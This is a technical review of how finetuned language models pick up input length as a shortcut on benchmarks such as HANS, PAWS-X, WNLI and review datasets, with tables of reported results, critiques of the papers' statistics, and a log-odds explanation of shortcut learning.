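In 2019, BERT finetuned on MNLI scored 84% on that benchmark. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs right, depending on the rule, but only 4% to 16% of the non-entailed pairs. It got none right when the subject and object were swapped. McCoy and colleagues also gave HANS to crowd workers, who scored 76%, and to three linguists, who scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so they were making a different kind of mistake from BERT.

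The training data explains much of BERT's failure. Of the nearly 393,000 training examples in MNLI, 2,158 fit the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it.

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) finetuned models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table gives accuracy after one and after six passes through the training data.

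| Model | Passes | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Larger models and longer training both helped a great deal, while accuracy on MNLI itself rose by only one or two points.

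Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the last two columns, which makes BERT-base look better than it is. Its gap shrank from 94 points to 19, mostly because it got worse on the pairs where the rule works. Its average over the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it had stopped following the rule without learning much in its place. RoBERTa-base did improve, with its average rising from about 55% to 87%.

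PAWS was harder for models that had not been trained on such pairs. BERT finetuned only on ordinary Quora questions scored 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS, and the best model that Bandel and colleagues tested reached 56.6%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored higher than both, since fewer than a third of those pairs are paraphrases.

Training on suitable data mostly removes the problem. BERT's score rose from 33.5% to 85.0% when Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training set. In 2019, Yang and colleagues finetuned a multilingual BERT on the PAWS training pairs, and it scored 93.5% on the English part of PAWS-X.

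More recently, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) got 82% on HANS from GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt, compared with an average of 52% from BERT-base finetuned on MNLI (*When Does Meaning Backfire?*). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score well above 82%. The PAWS-X and WNLI results above are older still and are even weaker evidence about current models.

### Small training sets can bring a shortcut in

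Finetuning can also lower a model's accuracy on HANS. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa-large the task as a fill-in-the-blank question without finetuning it, and it scored 62.6% on HANS. Finetuning on 512 MNLI examples per label raised its MNLI accuracy from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its HANS accuracy to 54.8%. In the lexical overlap part of HANS, the finetuned model got nearly all the entailed pairs right but fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs.

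Utama and colleagues found that the number of passes made little difference to this, which seems to contradict Bandel and colleagues. The size of the training sets probably explains the disagreement. Bandel and colleagues used all of MNLI, so every pass included the 261 counterexamples. A random sample of 1,536 examples would contain about one, so extra passes over it couldn't teach a model much about the exceptions.

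The same reasoning applies to length. Schoch and Ji finetuned models on only 200 examples at a time, chosen by length so that none broke the pattern.

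## What happens when the finetuning examples are chosen by length?

When one label's training examples are all short and the other's are all long, a finetuned model gets worse at recognising each label in examples of the opposite length. Schoch and Ji found this on HANS and PAWS-X, where length normally gives almost no cue to the answer. Because they added the cue to the training data, their experiment is more direct evidence of a length shortcut than a comparison of existing datasets. The PAWS-X results are the most convincing, since the models may have learned sentence patterns instead of length on HANS, and WNLI has too few test pairs to support a firm conclusion.

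### How Schoch and Ji made length predict the label

Schoch and Ji made "true" the short label by taking the shortest "true" pairs and the longest "false" pairs in the training data. They also ran the reverse, with long "true" pairs and short "false" ones, and picked examples at random as a control. They used 100 examples per label for finetuning and eight per label for in-context learning.

The table gives the average input lengths of the 16 prompt examples, in tokens, with the "true" average first.

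| | Short "true", long "false" | Long "true", short "false" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 13 and 27 | 27 and 15 | 20 and 21 |
| PAWS-X | 28 and 84 | 86 and 28 | 58 and 54 |
| WNLI | 20 and 82 | 85 and 20 | 41 and 35 |

Schoch and Ji call this a "worst-case scenario", because no other choice of examples would put the two labels further apart in length. Ordinary datasets have much weaker length cues, so the experiment can show that a model is able to learn a length shortcut, but not how often this happens in practice.

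These averages are for the prompts. The finetuning sets must have been somewhat less extreme, since they included examples from further down the list. This hardly matters for HANS and PAWS-X, which have tens of thousands of training pairs. WNLI has only 635, so 100 pairs are almost a third of those with each label. The length gap in its finetuning set was probably between 20 and 35 tokens, compared with more than 60 in the prompts, judging by the averages Schoch and Ji give for the longest and shortest quarter and half of WNLI.

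They finetuned with LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation", a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the finetuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. Training changes only *A* and *B*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* together contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. The model still learns from labelled examples by reducing its errors, so nothing about LoRA rules out a shortcut.

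The five models were Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion each), OPT (6.7 billion) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Schoch and Ji chose this range because they ran each experiment on a single graphics processor. All five are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### What a shortcut looks like across length bins

Schoch and Ji sorted each validation set by input length, split it into six bins of equal size, and measured accuracy for each label in each bin.

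Suppose a model's training set had short "true" pairs and long "false" pairs. If the model learned a length shortcut, it will answer "true" too often for short pairs and "false" too often for long ones. Its accuracy on "true" pairs should then fall from the shortest bin to the longest, while its accuracy on "false" pairs rises. Other faults would produce different patterns:

| What the model does | Accuracy on "true" pairs, from short to long | Accuracy on "false" pairs, from short to long |
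|---|---|---|
| Uses length | Falls | Rises |
| Finds long pairs harder | Falls | Falls |
| Favours the answer "true" at every length | High throughout | Low throughout |
| Judges meaning equally well at every length | High throughout | High throughout |

Measuring accuracy separately for each label is essential because overall accuracy can hide a reliance on length. In the shortest bin, a model that used only length would get every "true" pair right and every "false" pair wrong. In the longest bin, it would do the reverse. If each bin had equal numbers of both labels, the model's overall accuracy would be 50% in both, the same as random guessing. Schoch and Ji plot the sum of the two accuracies, which has the same weakness, but their charts show each label in its own colour, so both trends remain visible.

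Running the experiment in both directions helps check whether a length shortcut causes the two trends. If it does, the trends should swap when the training lengths swap. If long "true" pairs were hard to recognise for some reason unrelated to training, they would stay hard whichever label had the long training examples.

In the random control, the model is finetuned on randomly chosen pairs from HANS or PAWS-X, which give it almost no length cue to learn. Any difference between the bins must therefore come mostly from the validation pairs or from behavior the model had before finetuning.

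### The results on HANS and PAWS-X

When the models were given short examples of one label and long examples of the other, they were less accurate on long validation pairs of the first label and short pairs of the second. Schoch and Ji report this on both benchmarks, for finetuning and for in-context learning. They describe the result for the five models together, but the strength of the effect has to be judged separately for each model, as their bar charts show.

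The PAWS-X result is hard to explain without length. The dataset's sentences follow no fixed templates, and both labels come largely from the same source sentences. Each bin has about 333 validation pairs, or roughly 167 per label, so the standard error for one label in one bin is about 4 percentage points. A large difference between the shortest and longest bins is therefore unlikely to be chance.

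Long sentences also tend to have more names, commas and clauses than short ones, and a model could have used any of these instead of length. But in ordinary text these features increase with length, so a model that counted commas would make much the same mistakes as one that counted words. Which feature the model used therefore matters little to someone who wants to know whether it can be trusted on long sentences.

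The error bars in the charts show the variation over four trials, which Schoch and Ji ran to reduce the effect of example order. But the longest and shortest pairs in a dataset are the same every time, apart from ties, so the trials with length-selected examples varied mainly in order, while the random trials also varied in which examples they used. If the 100 longest non-paraphrases in PAWS-X have some other peculiarity, all four trials share it, and the error bars would not reflect its effect.

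### WNLI has about six pairs per label in each bin

Schoch and Ji also describe a length bias in Llama 3 after finetuning on WNLI, whichever label had the short examples. This is much weaker evidence, because the validation set has only 71 pairs. Each bin has about 12 pairs, roughly six per label, so one pair changes a label's accuracy in that bin by about 17 points.

A model whose answers were unrelated to length and right half the time could still show a large accuracy gap between the shortest and longest bins by chance. With six pairs of a label in each bin, the gap for that label would be at least 33 percentage points about 39% of the time, and at least 50 points about 15% of the time. Averaging over four trials can't fix the problem of small bins, because every trial uses the same 71 pairs.

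The full pattern is less likely to arise by chance, because one label's accuracy has to fall while the other's rises, as predicted. If the same model's errors on the two labels were independent, it would produce differences of 33 points or more in both about 4% of the time. Seeing the pattern in several models would strengthen the evidence a little, but less than the same number of independent tests would, because the models all answer the same few pairs and may find the same ones difficult.

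Two bins would be better than six. Each would have about 18 pairs per label, so one pair would move accuracy by less than 6 points. The comparison would lose the most extreme lengths, but WNLI is too small for more bins.

The validation pairs are the same under every kind of training, so the random control can show whether a bin happens to contain difficult pairs. But six pairs are still too few to be a reliable sample, and the control doesn't rule out memorised hypotheses, which on WNLI can cause the same errors as a length shortcut. Under random selection, memorised hypotheses aren't tied to length, so the errors they cause should be spread more evenly over the bins. A difference between the two kinds of training could therefore come from memorisation, length, or both.

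### On HANS, length may stand in for sentence type

HANS has 5,000 validation pairs in each bin, so chance is not a concern. Its template-generated sentences are a problem, though, because the shortest and longest pairs probably come from very few templates. This is an inference from how McCoy and colleagues built the dataset, since Schoch and Ji don't list the pairs they selected.

The lengths make it possible to work out the likely templates. The fixed wording of the HANS prompt ("Question:", "True or False?" and "Answer:") takes up eight tokens, counting punctuation. The shortest "true" examples have 13 tokens, which leaves five for the premise and hypothesis together. In all but one of the templates that McCoy and colleagues list, both sentences contain "the", and a pair needs at least seven words. The exception has an adjective in the premise, as in "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer".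 A version without an object would have exactly five words:

- **Premise:** Happy professors shouted.
- **Hypothesis:** Professors shouted.

The shortest "false" examples have 15 tokens, which leaves seven words. Only one "false" template seems able to produce such a short pair, the one that opens with an adverb such as "probably":

- **Premise:** Probably the artists slept.
- **Hypothesis:** The artists slept.

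The longest pairs with each label have 27 tokens. They are probably versions of the longest templates that McCoy and colleagues list, whose premises open with a subordinate clause. For example, "Although the secretaries recommended the managers, the judges supported the scientist" entails that the judges supported the scientist, but the same sentence with "unless" instead of "although" doesn't.

Each template has about 1,000 training pairs, so the 100 finetuning examples for each label could all come from one or two templates. When "true" was the short label, a model could have learned, without using length, that premises beginning with an adjective get "true" and premises beginning with a subordinate clause get "false".

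Such a rule could easily produce the same charts as a length shortcut. Take the reverse condition, in which the short examples are "false" and probably all begin with words like "probably". The model might learn to answer "false" whenever a sentence opens with an adverb. It would then get this validation pair wrong:

- **Premise:** Certainly the lawyers resigned.
- **Hypothesis:** The lawyers resigned.

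The pair is short and "true", so the error lowers accuracy on short "true" pairs, as a length shortcut would. BERT made a similar mistake in McCoy and colleagues' work, when it apparently learned to reject every pair with a passive premise.

Accuracy on HANS can also vary greatly between templates for reasons unrelated to length. In that earlier work, BERT, which had not been trained on HANS, recognised about half of the cases where a clause after "if" or "unless" is not entailed. For example, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not entail "The senators ran". BERT recognised none of the cases where the hypothesis was the main clause instead. The second type tends to be longer, so accuracy plotted by length would have dropped for long "false" pairs even though nobody had selected the training data by length.

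The random control accounts for differences in difficulty like this one, because they would also appear after training on randomly chosen pairs. It doesn't address the main objection, because a random sample of 200 pairs contains about six or seven from each of the 30 templates, which removes both the link between length and label and the link between template and label. If the bias then disappears, either link could have caused it.

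Two other tests could separate them. Researchers could report accuracy by template within each bin, since a model that uses length should be biased towards the same answer for all templates of similar length. They could also build long and short versions of the same sentence type, for example by adding "from the small town near the coast" after a noun, and select finetuning examples by length within each type. "Although" pairs and "unless" pairs would work well because they have the same structure and opposite labels.

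### Model size and number of examples

Schoch and Ji then tested what makes the bias stronger or weaker, but only for in-context learning. Their results may not apply to finetuning, which changes the model's weights and used over ten times as many examples.

To test the effect of model size, four versions of OPT, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, received 16 examples selected by length. Models of all sizes could show a length bias, but its strength did not consistently rise or fall with size. It depended on the combination of model and dataset.

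Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied prompt shortcuts more generally in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* and found, in contrast, that larger models were more likely to use them in classification and extraction tasks. A larger model may be better at spotting any pattern in its prompt, including an unwanted one. It may also be better at the task itself, which would make it less likely to use a shortcut, so the effect of size could well differ between tasks. Schoch and Ji believe their results extend to models above 8 billion parameters, but they didn't test any.

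A length-selected prompt fits a rule about length and a rule about meaning equally well, so the kind of task may affect which rule the model follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports experiments with GPT-3 models on prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models had clear preferences, such as strongly favouring sentiment over punctuation. A model might likewise ignore length when it judges film reviews but rely on it for HANS, where the intended rule is harder to pick up from a few examples.

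The number of examples had a clearer effect. Schoch and Ji tried 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 examples with Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. The bias generally began at around eight examples and usually became stronger as they added more. For Llama 3 on PAWS-X, the accuracy gap between short and long pairs was larger with length-selected examples than with random ones.

A growing length gap can't explain this, because adding examples means including less extreme ones. When "true" was the short label in PAWS-X, the average length gap shrank from 59 tokens with two examples to 54 with 32. In Schoch and Ji's figures for HANS, the gap is exactly 14 tokens at every number of examples, so HANS is the cleanest comparison. The extra examples seem to help simply by repeating the pattern, although on HANS they also repeat the sentence types.

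The random prompts were also a flawed control because they apparently didn't always contain equal numbers of each label. With two examples per prompt, the "true" examples from HANS averaged 18.80 tokens over the four trials. That average is possible with five whole numbers but not with four, so at least one prompt must have had two "true" examples. An uneven prompt can push a model towards the more common answer. This should affect short and long pairs alike, so it is unlikely to create or hide a length bias, but it makes the overall accuracy of the two conditions harder to compare.

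This experiment can't show whether finetuning or prompting produces the stronger bias, because the two methods used different numbers of examples. Giving both the same number wouldn't be entirely fair either. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2025) reports that finetuning needs more data than in-context learning, though it can do better once it has enough. A fair comparison would vary the number of examples for both methods and compare their bias where they learn the task equally well from random examples.

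### How large must the length gap be?

In their last test of the cause, Schoch and Ji kept 16 prompt examples but made the length gap between the labels smaller. They drew eight pairs at random from the longest 25%, 50% or 75% of one label's pairs, instead of taking the eight longest, and did the same with the shortest pairs of the other label.

They print these levels as 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75%, but they must mean 25%, 50% and 75%. Each WNLI label has a little over 300 training pairs, and 0.25% of that is less than one pair, too few to draw eight from. The average lengths also fit the larger percentages. The table gives the gap between the two labels' average lengths in tokens, with a range where the two directions differ.

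| Examples drawn from | HANS | PAWS-X | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight most extreme pairs per label | 12–14 | 55–58 | 62–65 |
| The most extreme 25% | 5.1–6.7 | 28 | 31–35 |
| The most extreme 50% | 3.0–3.9 | 18 | 19–21 |
| The most extreme 75% | 1.6–2.3 | 9 | 9–12 |

Llama 3 showed a length bias at all of these levels on HANS and PAWS-X, and a larger gap led to a larger difference in accuracy between short and long pairs. This slightly weakens the objection about templates. The shortest quarter of the "true" pairs in HANS must come from several sentence types, so the model couldn't have relied on a single one. But short and long pairs would still differ in their mix of types.

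Schoch and Ji conclude that a gap of about three tokens is enough to produce the bias, and they attribute this figure to the 75% level on HANS. But their averages show a gap of only 1.6 to 2.3 tokens at that level. Three tokens matches the gap at the 50% level in one direction. If the bias at the 75% level is real, a smaller gap than they claim is enough to produce it.

The 75% level is close to having no length selection, because the randomly chosen HANS prompts already had a length gap of 1.1 tokens, with "false" pairs slightly longer. Any bias at that level should be small, and the random control is essential for telling it apart from ordinary differences between the bins.

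The average length gap is also a poor measure of how useful length is to the model. At the 50% level, one label's examples come from the longer half and the other's from the shorter half. Apart from ties, a length cut-off still separates them almost perfectly, even though the averages on HANS are only three or four tokens apart. At the 75% level the two groups overlap, and the best cut-off would be right for only about two thirds of the examples, or roughly 11 out of 16. Moving from 50% to 75% therefore makes the gap smaller and length a less reliable cue, so the experiment can't show which change weakened the bias.

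## How does reliance on length grow with the strength of the cue?

The better length predicts the label in training, the more a finetuned model tends to rely on it. When length predicted the label perfectly, several models made almost no use of meaning. Most of this evidence comes from customer reviews. A model's reliance on length also depends on how easily it can use the meaning.

### Cutting datasets so that length gives the label away

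Baillargeon and Lamontagne finetuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI, QNLI, and customer reviews from Amazon and Yelp. In QNLI, the model predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in the two review datasets, whether a review is positive or negative.

They deleted training examples until no two labels overlapped in input length:

| | Training examples they kept |
|---|---|
| QNLI | Entailment up to 48 tokens, non-entailment above 48 |
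| MNLI | Entailment up to 31 tokens, neutral from 32 to 45, contradiction above 45 |
| Amazon | Positive up to 92 tokens, negative above 92 |
| Yelp | Positive up to 127 tokens, negative above 127 |

Examples with different labels are closer in length here than in Schoch and Ji's skewed training sets for HANS and PAWS-X, since a 48-token QNLI pair can have a different label from a 49-token one. But length still predicts every training label correctly.

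Baillargeon and Lamontagne then used the same limits to split each test set in two. The matching test contains the examples that obey the length rule, and the reversed-length test contains the rest.

| | Training data | Original test | Matching test | Reversed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Unaltered | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| QNLI | Altered | 46.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | Unaltered | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
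| MNLI | Altered | 34.1 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| Amazon | Unaltered | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Amazon | Altered | 53.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Yelp | Unaltered | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Yelp | Altered | 56.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

RoBERTa normally gets about 82% of the matching MNLI pairs right, so its perfect scores mean that it also used length to classify the pairs it normally gets wrong.

### What a score of 46.3% means

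The original QNLI test combines the matching and reversed-length tests. The altered model got every example right in the first and every example wrong in the second, so its score of 46.3% is the share of test examples that follow the length rule. Since this is less than half, entailed pairs in QNLI must tend to be slightly longer than the others, perhaps because a longer sentence is more likely to contain an answer. The altered training data taught the model the opposite of this natural trend.

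The review models also did no better than the best rule using only length. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Sequence Length Learning Impacts on Transformer Models* (2022), puts that rule's F1 score at 53.4% on Amazon and 55.9% on Yelp. The altered models had accuracies of 53.4% and 56.0%.

The MNLI figures are harder to explain. Scores of 100% on one part and 13.3% on the other average 34.1% only if about 24% of the test pairs fit the length rule. But the limits divide the data into thirds by length, so about a third of the pairs should fit it. The unaltered model's three scores also imply a share of at least 25%, even allowing for rounding. One of the MNLI figures may therefore be wrong. If a third of the pairs fit the rule, a model using only length would score about 33% overall and zero on the reversed-length test. The 13.3% score is above zero but still far below the 33% expected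 from guessing, so the model clearly relied heavily on length.

### From almost full overlap to none

Real datasets rarely separate their labels completely, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also tried weaker cues on the two review datasets. They measured the strength of a cue by overlap, the share of the two labels' length distributions that coincides. An overlap of 100% means that length carries no information about the label. If both labels are equally common, the best rule using only length has an accuracy of

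$$1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2}$$

This formula gives about 54% for Amazon's natural overlap of 92% and 56% for Yelp's 88%, close to the F1 scores above. The table also includes the formula's values for the altered training sets, which are only approximate because the deletions may have made one label more common.

| Overlap in training | Best length-only rule | Amazon, matching | Amazon, reversed | Yelp, matching | Yelp, reversed |
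|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (92% and 88%) | 54% and 56% | 95 | 94 | 98 | 97 |
| 80% | 60% | 97 | 77 | 99 | 89 |
| 50% | 75% | 98 | 38 | 99 | 43 |
| 25% | 88% | 99 | 15 | 100 | 19 |
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

As the overlap shrinks, accuracy rises on the matching test and falls on the reversed-length test. If having less training data had simply made the model worse, accuracy would have fallen on both. On the original Amazon test, which mixes both kinds of examples, accuracy falls from 95% to 53%.

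At 50% overlap, length alone predicts only about 75% of the training labels, while a model that judges the text can get about 95% right. Surprisingly, the Amazon model still got only 38% of the reversed-length reviews right, so it didn't simply adopt the more accurate of the two rules.

The way the researchers created the overlap may explain this. To reach 50% on Amazon, they removed negative reviews below 60 tokens and positive reviews above 125. Every training review below 60 tokens was then positive and every one above 125 was negative, so length predicted the label perfectly in those ranges and much less well in between. The steady decline in the table may therefore mean that more test reviews fell into the ranges with only one label, not that the model relied more on length everywhere. The paper doesn't report accuracy by length bin, which would help distinguish these explanations.

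An experiment without such sharp cut-offs supports this explanation. In *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They replaced the words with random numbers, so length was the only thing the network could learn, and drew the lengths for each label from a bell curve.

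| Overlap | Best length-only rule | LSTM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

At 80% overlap, the LSTM hardly used the cue even though it had no other cue to use. At the same overlap, RoBERTa had already lost 17 points on the reversed-length Amazon reviews. The two networks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that overlap alone is a poor measure of risk. Baillargeon and colleagues treat an overlap below 80% as a warning sign, but that threshold looks too lenient if some lengths occur with only one label.

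### Changing the length and nothing else

The same paper has unusually direct evidence that length itself caused the errors. The researchers trained an LSTM on Amazon reviews in which every positive review was shorter than every negative one, and it classified only 7.0% of reviews correctly when the lengths were reversed. They then truncated the long positive reviews and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text. This added no information, but accuracy rose to 90.4%. An LSTM trained on the unaltered data scored 92.8% on the edited reviews, so the editing did little damage to their meaning.

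The Amazon figures need some caution. The LSTM paper and the RoBERTa paper report the same three scores for ordinary training (94.7%, 95.1% and 94.1%), although the networks are very different. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so some numbers may have been carried over from one paper to the other. The earlier version of the RoBERTa paper also reported 7% on Amazon's reversed-length test at no overlap, the same as the LSTM's score. The later version reports 0%, which fits the other results better. Yelp shows the same pattern without these problems, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on Amazon.

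Baillargeon and Lamontagne ran each condition only once. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 97% to zero, but it could explain part of a smaller difference, such as the one between Amazon and Yelp at 80% overlap. They also tested partial overlap only on reviews, so their work doesn't show how quickly reliance on length would grow in an entailment model.

### Other models

They repeated the no-overlap experiment on Yelp with three more models. RoBERTa-large has more parameters than RoBERTa-base, Electra was pretrained differently, and BigBird can read longer texts. All four models scored 100% on the matching test and close to zero on the reversed one. On the original test, they scored between 56.4% and 57.6%.

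The paper reports reversed-length scores of 0.001% to 0.023%, but these are probably proportions (0.1% to 2.3%), because 0.001% of the reversed part of Yelp's 38,000-review test set would be less than one review. Either way, neither the larger size nor the other designs made much difference. However, all four models are encoders and far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples, such as a date in every correct answer. Accuracy often fell when the pattern was more common, but on some mathematics tasks it stayed the same or rose. None of the patterns was a length cue, but the results are a reason not to assume that larger models follow RoBERTa's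 curve.

### The cue competes with the meaning

How much a model relies on length also depends on how well it can do the task without using length. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted a length cue in two datasets. In one, the model had to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, and in the other it had to sort news articles into four topics. About 80% of the training examples followed a length rule, such as short thrillers and long romances, and the reversed-length test contained only examples that broke it.

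With ordinary training, accuracy on film descriptions was 79.4% when the length cue matched training, but only 20.9% when it was reversed. On news, accuracy fell much less, from 92.6% to 75.6%. The words of a news article usually make its topic obvious, so length adds less information.

Grunenwald and colleagues then made meaning a less reliable predictor of the label by mislabeling some training examples, while keeping the length cue equally strong. The table shows accuracy on the reversed-length test, averaged over two strengths of the cue.

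| Wrong labels in training | Films | News |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.2 | 75.4 |
| 10% | 38.4 | 55.4 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 42.2 |
| 25% | 12.6 | 36.6 |

With no wrong labels, the film score is 54.2%, so the main result of 20.9% probably comes from training with about 20% wrong labels. The comparison between films and news above is therefore not entirely fair, but news also did better at every level in the table.

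These models relied on length even though about a fifth of their training examples broke the rule. However, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Full finetuning could have made the sentences' meaning easier for the models to use, and might have weakened their reliance on length.

For entailment, this suggests that a cue of a given strength should do more harm when the pairs are difficult or badly labelled. None of these studies tested that directly.

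### Cues that nobody planted

Ordinary MNLI contains a weak length cue, and models use it. Ravuru and Srivastava found that when the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, the pair is neutral 60% of the time. Editing such pairs to remove the length difference lowered the probability that BERT and RoBERTa assigned to "neutral" by about 11 points. This is an upper limit on the effect of length, since the edits could also remove other cues.

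This is consistent with the nearly equal scores of Baillargeon and Lamontagne's unaltered MNLI model, because they split the test by total input length, not by the relative lengths of premise and hypothesis. According to Ravuru and Srivastava's figures, the pattern also occurs in only about 5% of pairs, too few to change overall accuracy much.

A much stronger natural cue appears in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, the July 2026 study of fake news. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In another Urdu collection, Notri-Fact, both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words. The study finetuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on each collection and tested it on the other.

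| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind | 92.9% |
| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact | 95.3% |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |

The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 99.7% of the Notri-Fact articles fake, although only half of them were. A length shortcut would produce this error, because nearly all Notri-Fact articles are long compared with those in Ax-to-Grind. The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005, but that must be the F1 score for real articles alone. The average over both labels would be about 0.34.

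The collections differed in more than length. Political terms were among the most common words in Ax-to-Grind, while Notri-Fact had more cricket and entertainment. Notri-Fact joined each headline to the article's text. Ax-to-Grind took its fake news from fact-checking sites and social media captions. Expert journalists checked its labels, whereas Notri-Fact's labelling is less well documented. Any of these differences could have hurt accuracy, but they give less reason than length does to expect the model to call almost everything fake.

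The study's English results show why this pattern isn't proof of a length shortcut. A model trained on one English collection, WELFake, scored 50.0% on another, ISOT, and the reverse transfer scored 50.1%. But the models received only the first 256 tokens of each article, and articles averaged 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT, so truncation removed most differences in length. Publisher style is a more likely cause, at least for the model trained on ISOT, where all the real news came from Reuters.

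A better test would shorten the articles in both Urdu collections to the same number of words and repeat the transfer. If the model still labeled nearly everything fake, length could not be the main reason. The study's test with 50-word articles can't show whether it is, because it used only Ax-to-Grind.

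## Why does a model choose length when the meaning would also do?

Finetuning reinforces whatever reduces a model's errors, whether or not it relates to meaning. A model can therefore come to rely on length because length predicts the training labels better than meaning does, or because the model learns it more easily. Experiments support both explanations for shortcuts in general, but the evidence on length is mixed. Pretrained models represent the length of a text quite well, yet in several direct comparisons they relied more on grammar or meaning.

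### What finetuning rewards

For each training example, a classifier gives every label a probability. Finetuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for one example is usually

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct label. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives 0.01. The formula ignores how the model arrived at the probability, so any feature that raises it will do.

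In the skewed training sets for HANS and PAWS-X, a model could bring the loss close to zero by using either length or meaning. Which one it learns to use depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias comes from the network's design, its pretraining and the details of finetuning.

The order in which a model learns features also matters. Each example's gradient with respect to the model's logits is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label, so it is 50 times weaker at 99% than at 50%. If the model learns length first, and length predicts the label on every example, there is soon very little loss left to make it learn anything about meaning.

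### A calculation with two cues

Usually the two cues are not equally reliable. Suppose that "true" and "false" are equally common and that length points to the correct label in 80% of the training pairs. A convenient measure of a cue's strength is its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.39$$

Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that among pairs with the same label, meaning is equally likely to mislead the model whether or not length does. The best prediction then comes from adding the log-odds of the two cues when they agree and subtracting one from the other when they conflict.

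"Meaning" here is only the information the model has learned to extract from the text. Early in finetuning, this information may be crude and indicate the correct label only 65% of the time (log-odds of 0.62). Later, it may indicate the correct label 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.20).

| | Meaning right 65% of the time | Meaning right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of length | 1.39 | 1.39 |
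| Log-odds of meaning | 0.62 | 2.20 |
| Chance that length is right in a conflict | 68% | 31% |
| Best possible accuracy on similar data | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the same rule on a reversed-length test | 0% | 90% |

In the first case, the model follows length whenever length and meaning point to different labels. This is the best it can do on the training data, since following meaning would give it 65% accuracy instead of 80%. In the second case, it always follows meaning, because meaning predicts the label more than 80% of the time and is therefore more reliable than length.

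Even in the second case, length lowers the loss. The average loss is 0.33 with meaning alone and 0.25 with both cues, because the model can be more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they conflict. Adding length doesn't change any of the model's answers, so accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned to use it. But real pairs vary in difficulty, and when a pair's meaning is unclear, the same weight on length could decide the answer.

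The calculation fits the earlier experiment in which Grunenwald and colleagues mislabelled some training examples. With 25% of the labels wrong, meaning can match at most 75% of them, while length matched about 80%, and the models relied more on length. The calculation also fits RoBERTa's errors on Amazon reviews at 50% overlap, because the log-odds of length had no upper limit at lengths where only one label occurred in training.

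### Predictive features and available ones

The calculation describes a learner that makes the best possible use of both cues. Real networks can rely on a shortcut even more than such a learner would. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this excess by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

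Researchers generated artificial data with two features, each spread over the same 100 input numbers. The core feature's accuracy was fixed at 90%. They made the shortcut feature more available by scaling up its contribution to the input, then compared how much a trained network and a statistically optimal classifier relied on the shortcut.

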